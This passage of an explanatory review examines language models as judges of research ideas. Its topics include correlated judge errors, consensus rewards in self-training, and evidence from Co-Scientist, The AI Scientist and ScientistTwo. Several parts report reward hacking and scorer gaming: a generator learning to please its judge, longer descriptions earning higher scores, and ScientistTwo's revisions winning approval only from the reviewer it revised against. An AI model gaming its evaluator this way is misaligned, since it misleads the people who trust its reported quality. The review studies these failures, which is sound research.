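Running a learned scorer several times has the same limitation, since a scorer that overrates confident writing will probably do so every time. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a model against a set of plausible scorers, all correlated with the true goal. It also describes earlier work that averaged the weights of several reward models to reduce their individual errors, though averaging can't remove errors that the models share.

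## What goes wrong when models judge ideas by their own consensus?

Shared errors do the most damage when the main evidence for an idea is that language models agree about it. This model consensus can take several forms:

- **Self-grading.** A model rates its own ideas. The laboratory asks a chatbot for ways to read digits, then asks the same chatbot which is best.
- **Voting among samples.** One model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer wins. If 20 of 32 answers recommend rotated copies, the laboratory chooses them.
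- **A panel.** Several different models rate the ideas or vote, as when three models compared Scientific Thinker's ideas with its rivals'.

Averaging can't remove shared errors, so a panel of models improves on repeated samples from one model only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

A model may also favour its own work when grading it. High marks alone don't prove this, because the work may be good, so *IdeaScientist* measures excess self-preference, which is how much higher a judge rates its own model family than other judges do. Qwen3.6-27B had a negligible excess, smaller than Claude-4.8's. But comparing judges can't show whether they all overrate machine-written ideas.

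### How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

Suppose all judges make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The average of M judges is then as accurate as the average of n independent judges, where

n = M / (1 + (M − 1) × r)

Nine judges count as nine independent judges if r is 0, but as only about 1.6 (9 / 5.8) if r is 0.6. Adding judges soon stops helping, because n, the effective number of judges, can never exceed 1 / r, which is about 1.7 here.

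Here r is the correlation between errors, which nobody can calculate without knowing the right answers. The Spearman-Brown formula for averaging readers' ratings looks similar, but its r is the correlation between the ratings themselves. Two readers may agree because they notice the same strengths in a story, so a high correlation between ratings can be a good sign.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. Each question had a human reference answer, which in three of the datasets was the majority verdict of 100 people.

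| Task | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Independent judges the panel was worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first dataset) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| The same question (second dataset) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Which of two hypotheses is the better explanation? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

Picking the best single judge requires the reference answers, so the table doesn't show that one judge chosen in advance would beat the panel, but it does show that the other eight added little. On the first dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A simulation in which the judges had the same error rates but erred independently predicted 94% accuracy instead of 72%. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors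 had been independent.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of all. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. People did better, with ten annotators equivalent to an estimated four to six independent ones.

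*SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, reports a similar but more favourable result. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel also outperformed each of its members. Neither study tested research ideas, so the exact numbers may not carry over to them.

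### Why good but unfamiliar ideas suffer most

Language models learn from overlapping text, so they probably make similar predictions about what works. When an idea contradicts the usual advice, they are all likely to score it too low for the same reason.

Suppose a researcher at the digit-reading laboratory proposes discarding three quarters of the training images. This strange idea would raise accuracy to 95%, while the familiar idea of using rotated copies would reach 94%. Each judge's estimate is, on average, 3 points too low for the strange idea and correct for the familiar one, with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 points.

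| Judges averaged | Chance that the better idea wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 9 | 2% |

When judges share a mistake that counts against the better idea, a single judge's random error sometimes offsets it, and the better idea wins. Averaging more judges' scores removes the random errors but not the shared mistake, so a larger panel rejects the better idea more reliably. Without the shared mistake, the same nine judges would choose correctly 86% of the time.

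The example illustrates the bias but isn't evidence for it, because it assumes the bias exists. Measuring the bias directly would require ideas that models rejected and researchers later showed to be good, but researchers who trust the models' scores will rarely test the ideas that models reject.

### Asking thousands of scientists

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison between scientists and language-model judges. The researchers started with 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in chemistry and the social sciences. They used a language model to extract each preprint's scientific puzzle, background and hypotheses. They discarded any puzzle or background with a sentence that closely resembled those hypotheses, then asked 26 language models to generate new hypotheses from the rest.

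Each author received five AI-written hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper and rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. After quality checks, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained. The authors knew these puzzles as well as almost anyone, but they also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their scores.

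Three language-model judges then rated the hypotheses with the same instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension. The judges rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, much as models did on RINoBench, while the scientists gave weak ideas low marks. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

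The judges also rated the authors' original hypotheses. They found the machine-written ones more novel:

| Judge | Average novelty, machine-written | Average novelty, authors' own |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.67 | 4.36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.30 | 6.20 |

Bao and colleagues say that no expert evidence in their study supports this preference, but the study doesn't refute it either, because the scientists rated only the machine-written hypotheses. The papers' original hypotheses may have looked less novel because the background came from the papers' introductions, which usually lead up to the hypothesis. Human reviewers also judged machine ideas more novel in the 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, so the preference isn't unique to models. Still, a gap of 2.3 points on a nine-point scale would make Gemini a poor choice for deciding between a scientist's proposal and a generated one.

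Null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect, appeared in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model proposed them even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper had a null hypothesis, no model proposed one. Judges that rarely give low marks and generators that rarely predict no effect both push research towards positive claims.

Bao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that didn't mention a null result had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing suggests that ChatGPT contributed, but other changes in publishing could have caused the rise.

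### Do different models have the same ideas?

If models share expectations, they should propose similar ideas, and a model acting as judge would find another model's proposals familiar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, found that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, both within and across model families. According to Kohli, it also found that language-model judges are poorly calibrated on items where human annotators disagree.

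Bao and colleagues found the same clustering, but only among models that answer without reasoning first. Hypotheses from reasoning models did not differ significantly in spread from the human authors' hypotheses. If that holds generally, newer models may largely avoid the problem.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) found that reasoning made language models' ideas less varied. They collected the ideas behind 11,683 published papers, gave models the earlier work that had probably inspired each paper, and asked for a new idea. Another model then classified the motivation and method of every idea.

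| | Human ideas | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Main method is combining or unifying approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Switching on reasoning raised the first share from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without reasoning, these two models' ideas for the same paper were closer in meaning to each other than either was to the human idea.

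Bao and colleagues measured how far apart hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues counted types of idea. "Combine graph methods with protein data" and "combine economic models with climate data" are far apart in meaning but are the same type of idea, because both propose combining two things. The studies also compared different models. Chen and colleagues took their human ideas from published papers, so authors and reviewers had already filtered them. Researchers' first thoughts may include many more proposals to combine two things.

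### Training a model on its own majority vote

Consensus can also serve as the training reward. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers a question that comes without a solution many times. The system treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards only the answers that match it.

Judging by consensus can work very well on problems with definite answers. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports that it raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks. The paper's own method, which also considers how similar the reasoning behind the answers is and how confident the model was, gained 21.7 points.

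The success depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose a question has two possible answers:

| Answers sampled | Majority is right if each answer has a 60% chance | Majority is right if each answer has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two errors that this table combines. The first is sampling error, which shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows. The second occurs when the model prefers a wrong answer, and more samples then make that answer more likely to win the vote. Their remedy makes training more cautious on questions where the vote is close. It matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 settings, but it addresses only sampling error. Voting doesn't distinguish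 a wrong answer with strong support from a right one, and the researchers note that detecting such an answer generally requires outside information.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training can reinforce such a mistake. A popular wrong answer earns the reward, so the model produces it more often, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. If it crowds out the other answers, the model becomes even less able to correct itself. Wrong majorities were much more common on difficult problems, where people most need help.

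*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares majority voting with other rewards based on a model's own confidence and finds that all of them strengthen whatever the model already prefers. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the original model than on engineering choices. The exception was training on small, specialized datasets, which avoided collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong.

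Research ideas have no final answer to count, but a system can group them by meaning. EMPO, a method described by He and colleagues, rewards each output by the share of all sampled outputs that mean the same thing. Suppose the laboratory applied this rule to five ideas for reading digits, four of them versions of rotation and the fifth about pen strokes. Each rotation idea would earn 0.8 and the pen-stroke idea 0.2, which GRPO would convert into advantages of +0.5 and −2. Unlike the diversity rewards used for poems, this rule would penalize the only different idea even if it were the best.

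### When judges agree with experts

Newer judges look much better than those in Bao and colleagues' study. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three experts scored 72 AI research ideas on six dimensions, including novelty, importance and soundness. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. Weaker judges agreed less with the experts, and Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest correlation, at 0.43.

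*IdeaScientist* reports similar figures for 50 proposals. Two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56, and the best three language-model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 compared only ten pairs of machine-written research reports. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

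These results rule out the idea that strong judges' scores are noise or unrelated to experts' standards. They also suggest that agreement improves as models do. The contrast with Bao and colleagues' correlation of 0.35 is harder to interpret, because the studies differ in their fields, judges and experts. Pooling the ratings of thousands of scientists also lowers the correlation if some are generally stricter than others.

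Matching the agreement between experts is a lower standard than it sounds. *IdeaScientist* compared its judges with the average of two experts, which gave the judges an advantage because averaging removes some of the experts' individual noise. A third expert who agreed with each of the other two at 0.56 would have a correlation of 0.56 / √0.78 = 0.63 with their average. The best language-model judges fell slightly short of that. If Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-6 Astra with an average, the equivalent figure for a fourth expert would be about 0.67.

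A good correlation is also compatible with most of the problems in this section:

- **Overrating machine ideas.** Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. A judge that added two points to every machine-written idea would get the same result in Liu and colleagues' test, because GPT-6 Astra wrote all 72 ideas.
- **Avoiding extremes.** A judge that squeezed all its scores into the range from 6 to 7 could still rank ideas as the experts do.
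- **Missing a rare exception.** Suppose the experts place one of the 72 ideas two standard deviations above average. If the judge puts it one below average instead of one above, the correlation falls by only about 0.06.
- **Sharing the experts' mistakes.** Nobody carried out the ideas, so the experts and the judge could all have been wrong about the same ones.

*InsightPro* also reports two judges responding to the same superficial feature, the amount of detail in a description. Its agents wrote short descriptions of their ideas, then expanded them without changing the core idea. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both gave the longer versions higher scores for soundness and for novelty relative to the literature. In the version with several agents, average soundness rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5. Some of the increase may be deserved, because the agents also looked up more evidence, but Liu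 and colleagues conclude that the soundness score depends mainly on how detailed the description is.

### Learning from experts

Training the scorer on people's judgements is one way to reduce dependence on model consensus. Bao and colleagues paired hypotheses rated by the same scientist, so that differences in strictness between scientists would not affect the comparisons. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, adding a term for how far apart the two ratings were.

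| Share of pairs ranked as the scientist did | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research as a judge | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The last judge did poorly partly because it gave many hypotheses nearly the same rating. When language models compared two hypotheses directly, they scored 53% to 61%, but their choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way.

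Bao and colleagues compare their model with human reviewers, who agreed with one another on 61% of pairs. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from 26,731 conference submissions rather than second opinions on the same hypotheses. A model could also exceed 61% without judging better than a human reviewer. If each reviewer independently matched the general consensus with the same probability, 61% agreement would imply a probability of about 73%. A scorer that always matched the consensus would then agree with any one reviewer about 73% of the time.

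Expert ratings also favor the familiar. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they rated those hypotheses as less novel. An extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 points more willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. More senior scientists were less willing to pursue the machine-written hypotheses regardless of how they rated them. A reward model trained on willingness would learn these preferences. Training on separate ratings for probability, feasibility and novelty lets a laboratory decide how much novelty should count, but the model will need retraining as experts' standards change.

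### Using outside evidence

Evidence from outside the models and the experts can correct the errors of both. Experiments, computer checks and later citations can also be wrong, but usually for different reasons. In Kohli's first dataset, nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could raise this to at most 2.6. Adding one equally accurate scorer whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it to 3.2, with suitable weighting.

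The same principle applies in training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives verified answers more weight in the vote, so a correct minority answer can win. He et al. tested rewards for problems where checking a solution is easier than finding one. Performance kept improving without the usual collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary. Checking most research ideas requires an experiment, which is expensive. A laboratory can still test a few ideas that its judges rejected, since it would otherwise never discover a good idea that they all underrated.

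### Searching where researchers are unlikely to look

Artiles and colleagues changed the search itself, so that an idea gains from being one that few researchers would think of. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method and grouped these into 273 building blocks, which they call idea atoms. Two small models then score any combination of atoms:

- **Coherence** is how plausible it is that the atoms would appear together in one paper. The model learned this from the combinations in real papers.
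- **Availability** is how close the combination is to what existing researchers could be expected to propose. The model compares it with the past work of nearly 40,000 authors and takes the median similarity among the closest ones.

After putting both scores on a common scale, the system ranks combinations by

score = (1 − β) × coherence − β × availability

Suppose one combination has a coherence of 2 and an availability of 0.5, and another has a coherence of 1 and an availability of −1.5. The first scores higher when β = 0 (2 versus 1), but the second scores higher at the researchers' setting of β = 0.7 (1.35 versus 0.25). The researchers scored all 3.35 million combinations of three atoms and had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the top 300 into research ideas.

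| Source of 300 ideas | Equivalent number of completely different ideas |
|---|---|
| Claude, asked separately each time | 56.5 |
| Claude, writing all 300 in one session | 197.9 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 225.2 |
| Random combinations | 250.4 |

Most of Claude's repetition disappeared when it could see its earlier choices, so a laboratory can get much of the variety by including those choices in the prompt. Random combinations also give variety, so the harder test is the quality of the ideas. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave the method's ideas and Claude's the same average quality score, 4.03, and rated random combinations only slightly lower, at 3.75. With only ten ideas from each source, these ratings can't reliably separate the methods. Much of the remaining evidence on quality comes from GPT-5.5 as a judge, which is a weakness because the method is meant to escape preferences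 that models share.

A test against later papers avoids that problem. The researchers rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and checked whether its top 10,000 combinations, less than 1% of the total, appeared in papers from 2025.

| Weight on unavailability (β) | All 2025 combinations found (of 2,424) | Entirely new combinations found (of 1,411) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking, expected | 21 | 12 |
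| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Giving some weight to unavailability helped the system find new combinations, but too much made it miss nearly all of them. This test partly penalizes success, because an idea that few researchers would think of is unlikely to be published within a year. It also checks only whether ideas are published, not how good they are.

An unusual idea can become more conventional when a model develops it. Artiles and colleagues gave ten ideas from each source to an automated research system, which refined them, ran experiments and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ten initial ideas centred on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, but eight of the ten final reports did. None of the ideas from the new method shifted towards interpretability, but the sample is small and the researchers checked only for that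 theme.

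## Do the ideas that research systems choose turn out well?

A score is useful only if high-scoring ideas do well once someone works on them. Complete research systems provide some evidence on this because they choose, develop and often test ideas.

### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses in a tournament. A scientist writes a research goal, and agents built on the language model Gemini search the literature, propose hypotheses and review them. For a match between two leading hypotheses, Gemini simulates a debate among scientists and picks the better one. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a quick comparison instead. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) found that debates were more accurate than quick comparisons when both hypotheses had high ratings. Debates also nearly removed the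 model's preference for whichever hypothesis was presented second.

The system converts wins and losses into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200. In the standard Elo method, two formulas update a rating after a match:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one match can move a rating. Suppose the pen-stroke idea starts at 1,200 and is matched against the rotated copies, which have risen to 1,400. Its expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5) = 0.24. With K = 32, a win raises its rating by 32 × 0.76 = 24 points to 1,224, and the rotated copies fall to 1,376. A loss would lower its rating by only 8 points, because its expected result was already low.

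The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. As with the win rates used to train Scientific Thinker, the average rating never changes, because the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses.

Co-Scientist also writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the top-rated ones. It keeps the originals, so a bad revision can displace a good idea only by beating it. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses reached higher ratings than earlier ones. These ratings reflect debate wins, so the later hypotheses weren't necessarily closer to the truth. The system also summarizes recurring criticisms from earlier matches and adds the summary to later prompts, so the generator may partly be learning to produce what its judge rates highly.

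### Do higher ratings mean better hypotheses?

Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings against known answers by giving Co-Scientist questions from GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, even among answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't fully explain the pattern. The top-rated answers were correct for 78.4% of the questions.

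Open research questions are harder to judge. The researchers built a second test from 200 recent biology preprints and had the system try to rediscover each paper's hypothesis. They measured how well Co-Scientist's reviews separated correct ideas from incorrect ones, using a form of pairwise accuracy where guessing gives 50%. The reviews scored 52.1%, or 59.7% when they drew on lessons from earlier matches. These figures measure the reviews rather than the Elo ratings, but they make it risky to assume that the GPQA result holds for open problems.

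Experts also ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three language models on 11 biomedical goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would give each system an average of about 2.5, so the lead is small.

Laboratory tests provide stronger evidence. Most of the biomedical tests were searches for existing drugs that could be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and one was a search for ways to treat liver scarring.

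| What the researchers tested | Number tested | Number that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs that experts chose from the top 30 | 5 | 3 slowed or killed leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia drugs without earlier laboratory evidence for this use | 3 | 1 did so |
| Combinations of two or three leukaemia drugs | 7 | 2 had a clear joint benefit in both cell lines |
| Biological targets for treating liver scarring | 3 | 2 led to drugs that reduced scarring in miniature livers |

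In a separate test, Co-Scientist's top-ranked explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species matched a discovery that a laboratory had made but not yet published.

These are real successes, but they are little evidence that the ranking helped. Experts chose most of the candidates from the top of the list, and nobody tested a matching set from the bottom, so low-ranked drugs might have worked just as often. Success in a dish is also a modest standard. KIRA6, the only successful drug with no earlier evidence behind it, was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against a non-leukaemia control, but it was less potent against two of the other three leukaemia lines than against the control.

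### The AI Scientist and its reviewer

The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and its academic partners, produces complete machine-learning papers. It builds an archive of ideas and discards those too similar to published work. The original 2024 version also had the model rate its own ideas for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. Once experiments begin, the system selects by measured results instead. It tries many versions of the code and carries the best-performing one into the next stage.

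A language model then reviews the finished paper five times, and a final step combines the reviews into a decision to accept or reject. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares these decisions with real conference decisions. For papers from 2025, which can't have been in the model's training data, the automated reviewer matched human reviewers on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The human figures come from a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference.

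| | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | 52% | 17% |
| Rejects a paper that the conference accepted | 17% | 52% |

The automated reviewer accepts half of the bad papers, while the human reviewers reject half of the good ones. This difference matters for a system that writes mostly weak papers. If 20 of its 100 papers deserved acceptance, the automated reviewer would accept about 17 of these and 42 of the others, so only 29% of its picks would be good. Human reviewers would accept about 10 good papers and 14 bad ones, so 41% of their picks would be good.

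Yamada and colleagues also submitted three machine-written papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organizers' permission. Reviewers knew some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper, which described a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold. The organizers said they would probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned.

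The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. But one acceptance out of three isn't clear evidence that the papers were worse than typical workshop submissions, because three typical submissions would get at most one acceptance about 22% of the time.

People chose the three papers rather than relying on the system's scores. At each stage, the team picked the most promising outputs, checking whether the topic suited the workshop and whether the code did what the paper described. *FARS* (2026) released all 166 papers from its automated system's first public run without this kind of filtering. It collected 282 expert reviews of 140 of the papers and described the output as "occasionally strong".

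### What happens when people carry out the ideas?

None of these systems shows whether an idea's early score lasts, because people or experiments had already filtered the results. The main test of this used ideas from the 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which experts rated proposals without seeing any experiments. The experts judged machine ideas significantly more novel than human ones and slightly less feasible, and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

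In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out some of those ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea within it, without knowing whether it came from a person or a machine. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers could adjust the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed blind.

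| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for machine ideas and by 0.05 for human ideas. Machine ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures.

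After execution, human ideas scored higher on every measure, but none of the differences was significant when each idea counted once. Counting all 181 reviews separately made the human lead significant for excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, though not for novelty, but this overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project aren't independent. The machine ideas therefore lost their early lead in this study, but it remains unclear whether the human ideas were better.

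The researchers received ideas at random instead of the top-scoring ones, so lucky high scores can't explain the fall. The reviewers must have overrated the machine ideas as a group. The early scores were also a poor guide to individual ideas. They correlated only weakly with the later scores in most cases, and the correlation was moderately negative for the excitement scores of machine ideas.

The quality of the work doesn't seem to explain the fall either. Reviewers rated both groups' code equally good and their projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. People carrying out machine ideas spent fewer hours on them, 94 compared with 113, but reported more familiarity with the topic. For six machine ideas, the researchers replaced the planned evaluations by human participants with automatic ones to save time and money, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

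A more likely reason is that reviewers of an untested idea tend to assume it will work. One reviewer wrote that a proposal would deserve publication "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once the ideas had been tested, reviewers could see whether a method beat simple alternatives. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned before. A reward model trained on ratings of untested proposals would learn from scores based on the same optimistic assumption.

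The study covered only new ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the size of the fall may not apply to current models. The problem of judging ideas from text before they are tested is less likely to have gone away, because the judges who rated them too highly were human experts.

A smaller comparison in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and paired each with a rewritten version that nobody had tested. In ten pairs, a judge that saw only the final text preferred the untested version, and letting the judge look up papers didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge had no experimental evidence for preferring them.

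### Predicting an experiment before running it

A scorer could instead learn directly from experimental results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a language model reads two ideas with the same goal and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answer comes from measured results rather than review scores or citations.

Leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even when they could retrieve related papers, but a version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results reached 77% accuracy on published ideas. On pairs of ideas from natural language processing, it reached 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts. The experts' low accuracy is consistent with the weak correlations in the execution study, because both groups were trying to judge results from descriptions.

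The trained system had a pairwise accuracy of 63.6% on unpublished projects from a study of machine-generated ideas. Under the bell-curve model that converts pairwise accuracy into expected gains, selecting ideas this accurately would give about 41% of the benefit of perfect predictions. That gain is useful when predictions take seconds and experiments take weeks.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small trained models can match or beat leading general-purpose models at predicting which research ideas will succeed. The training data came from public leaderboards in natural language processing, which record how well published methods performed. The paper does not test whether the predictions help anyone shortlist ideas.

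A newer study, *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), comes closer to that use. Researchers at Amazon and several universities collected more than 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings, such as training a model from scratch or improving how it answers. The experiments took over 171,000 hours on H100 processors, or about 66 hours per record, so even a rough forecast could save money. The researchers asked language models to rank new experiments. Giving the models knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. Across 13 language models, adding such knowledge could improve the rankings more than switching to another model or letting the same model reason for longer.

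### ScientistTwo tests as it goes

A system that can run its experiments has less need to predict which ideas will work. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences and required it to devise a method for each that beat the published result. It succeeded on 86, or 80%.

ScientistTwo works through each problem in stages:

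1. It lists weaknesses of the published method, proposes ideas for fixing them, and sorts the ideas by a novelty score.
2. It tests an idea on part of the benchmark. A language model reads the results and decides whether to drop the idea, adjust it or continue.
3. It tests the surviving ideas on the full benchmark.
4. It writes new ideas based on what succeeded and failed. Each round tests one of these alongside an idea from the original list, for up to four rounds.
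5. It picks the best successful idea and removes parts of the method to find out which ones produce the gain.

The median improvement was 7.7% and the average was 25.2%, so a few very large gains raised the average. A typical run took two to three days and cost $3,765. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of the resulting papers with the accepted human papers. They rated the two groups equal overall, but rated the machine papers higher on experiments and very slightly lower on method. The comparison excludes the problems on which the system failed.

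ScientistTwo also revises its papers in response to feedback from ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer. Nam and colleagues checked the effect of these revisions with a second automated reviewer that was not used in making them. The table covers 49 papers.

| Rounds of revision | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 93.9% | 69.4% |

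Both reviewers' figures rose after the first round, which included new experiments, but only ScholarPeer's rose after the second. The outside reviewer's figure fell by just two papers in that round, which could be chance, but there is no sign that ScholarPeer's extra approval reflected better research.

### How much of the success comes from choosing ideas?

ScientistTwo's high success rate doesn't necessarily contradict the execution study, where each researcher had one idea and had to keep its method. ScientistTwo could drop an idea after a poor result and try another. It also used much newer models, mainly Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, so the comparison can't show whether it succeeded because its ideas were better or because it had more chances.

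Testing more ideas can by itself make success much more likely. With two ideas in each of four rounds, the system can test about eight per problem. If each had an independent 18% chance of beating the published result, at least one would succeed 80% of the time. A system whose ideas usually fail could therefore still solve most of its problems.

The real success rate per idea was probably higher, because most of the winning ideas appeared in the early rounds. This suggests the first ideas were already good. In later rounds, most winners were ideas the system had revised using experimental results, so feedback also mattered.

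There is much less evidence that ScientistTwo chose well before testing. It ranked its ideas by novelty rather than by how likely they were to work, and its novelty check retrieved only two papers per idea. Nam and colleagues don't report a comparison with testing the same ideas in random order. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that people gave the system problems from published papers, along with the datasets and measures of success, and finding a worthwhile question and a way to test it is often the hardest part of research.

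Selection is easier to trust when it follows testing. On a problem about medical measurements over time, one of ScientistTwo's methods beat the published result on five of six measures. The system still rejected it, because removing parts of the method showed that the gain came mainly from two standard training techniques and not from the new idea. AutoSOTA, which optimizes a single score, had counted a similar gain on the same paper as a success. No one could have made this distinction from the proposal alone, because it depended on experiments. However, ScientistTwo picks its best idea using the same benchmark on which it reports the improvement, so some of that improvement may be luck.

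The clearest estimate of how much better choices help comes from the Amazon-led study of predicted experiments, in which a system could select only a fixed number of candidates over several rounds. The best improvement it found was 15.8% larger when the predictor had knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting, and 11.6% larger when the knowledge came from other settings. An improvement of 10 points would become about 11.6 points in the first case and 11.2 in the second. These gains came from better selection, which relied on the results of earlier experiments.
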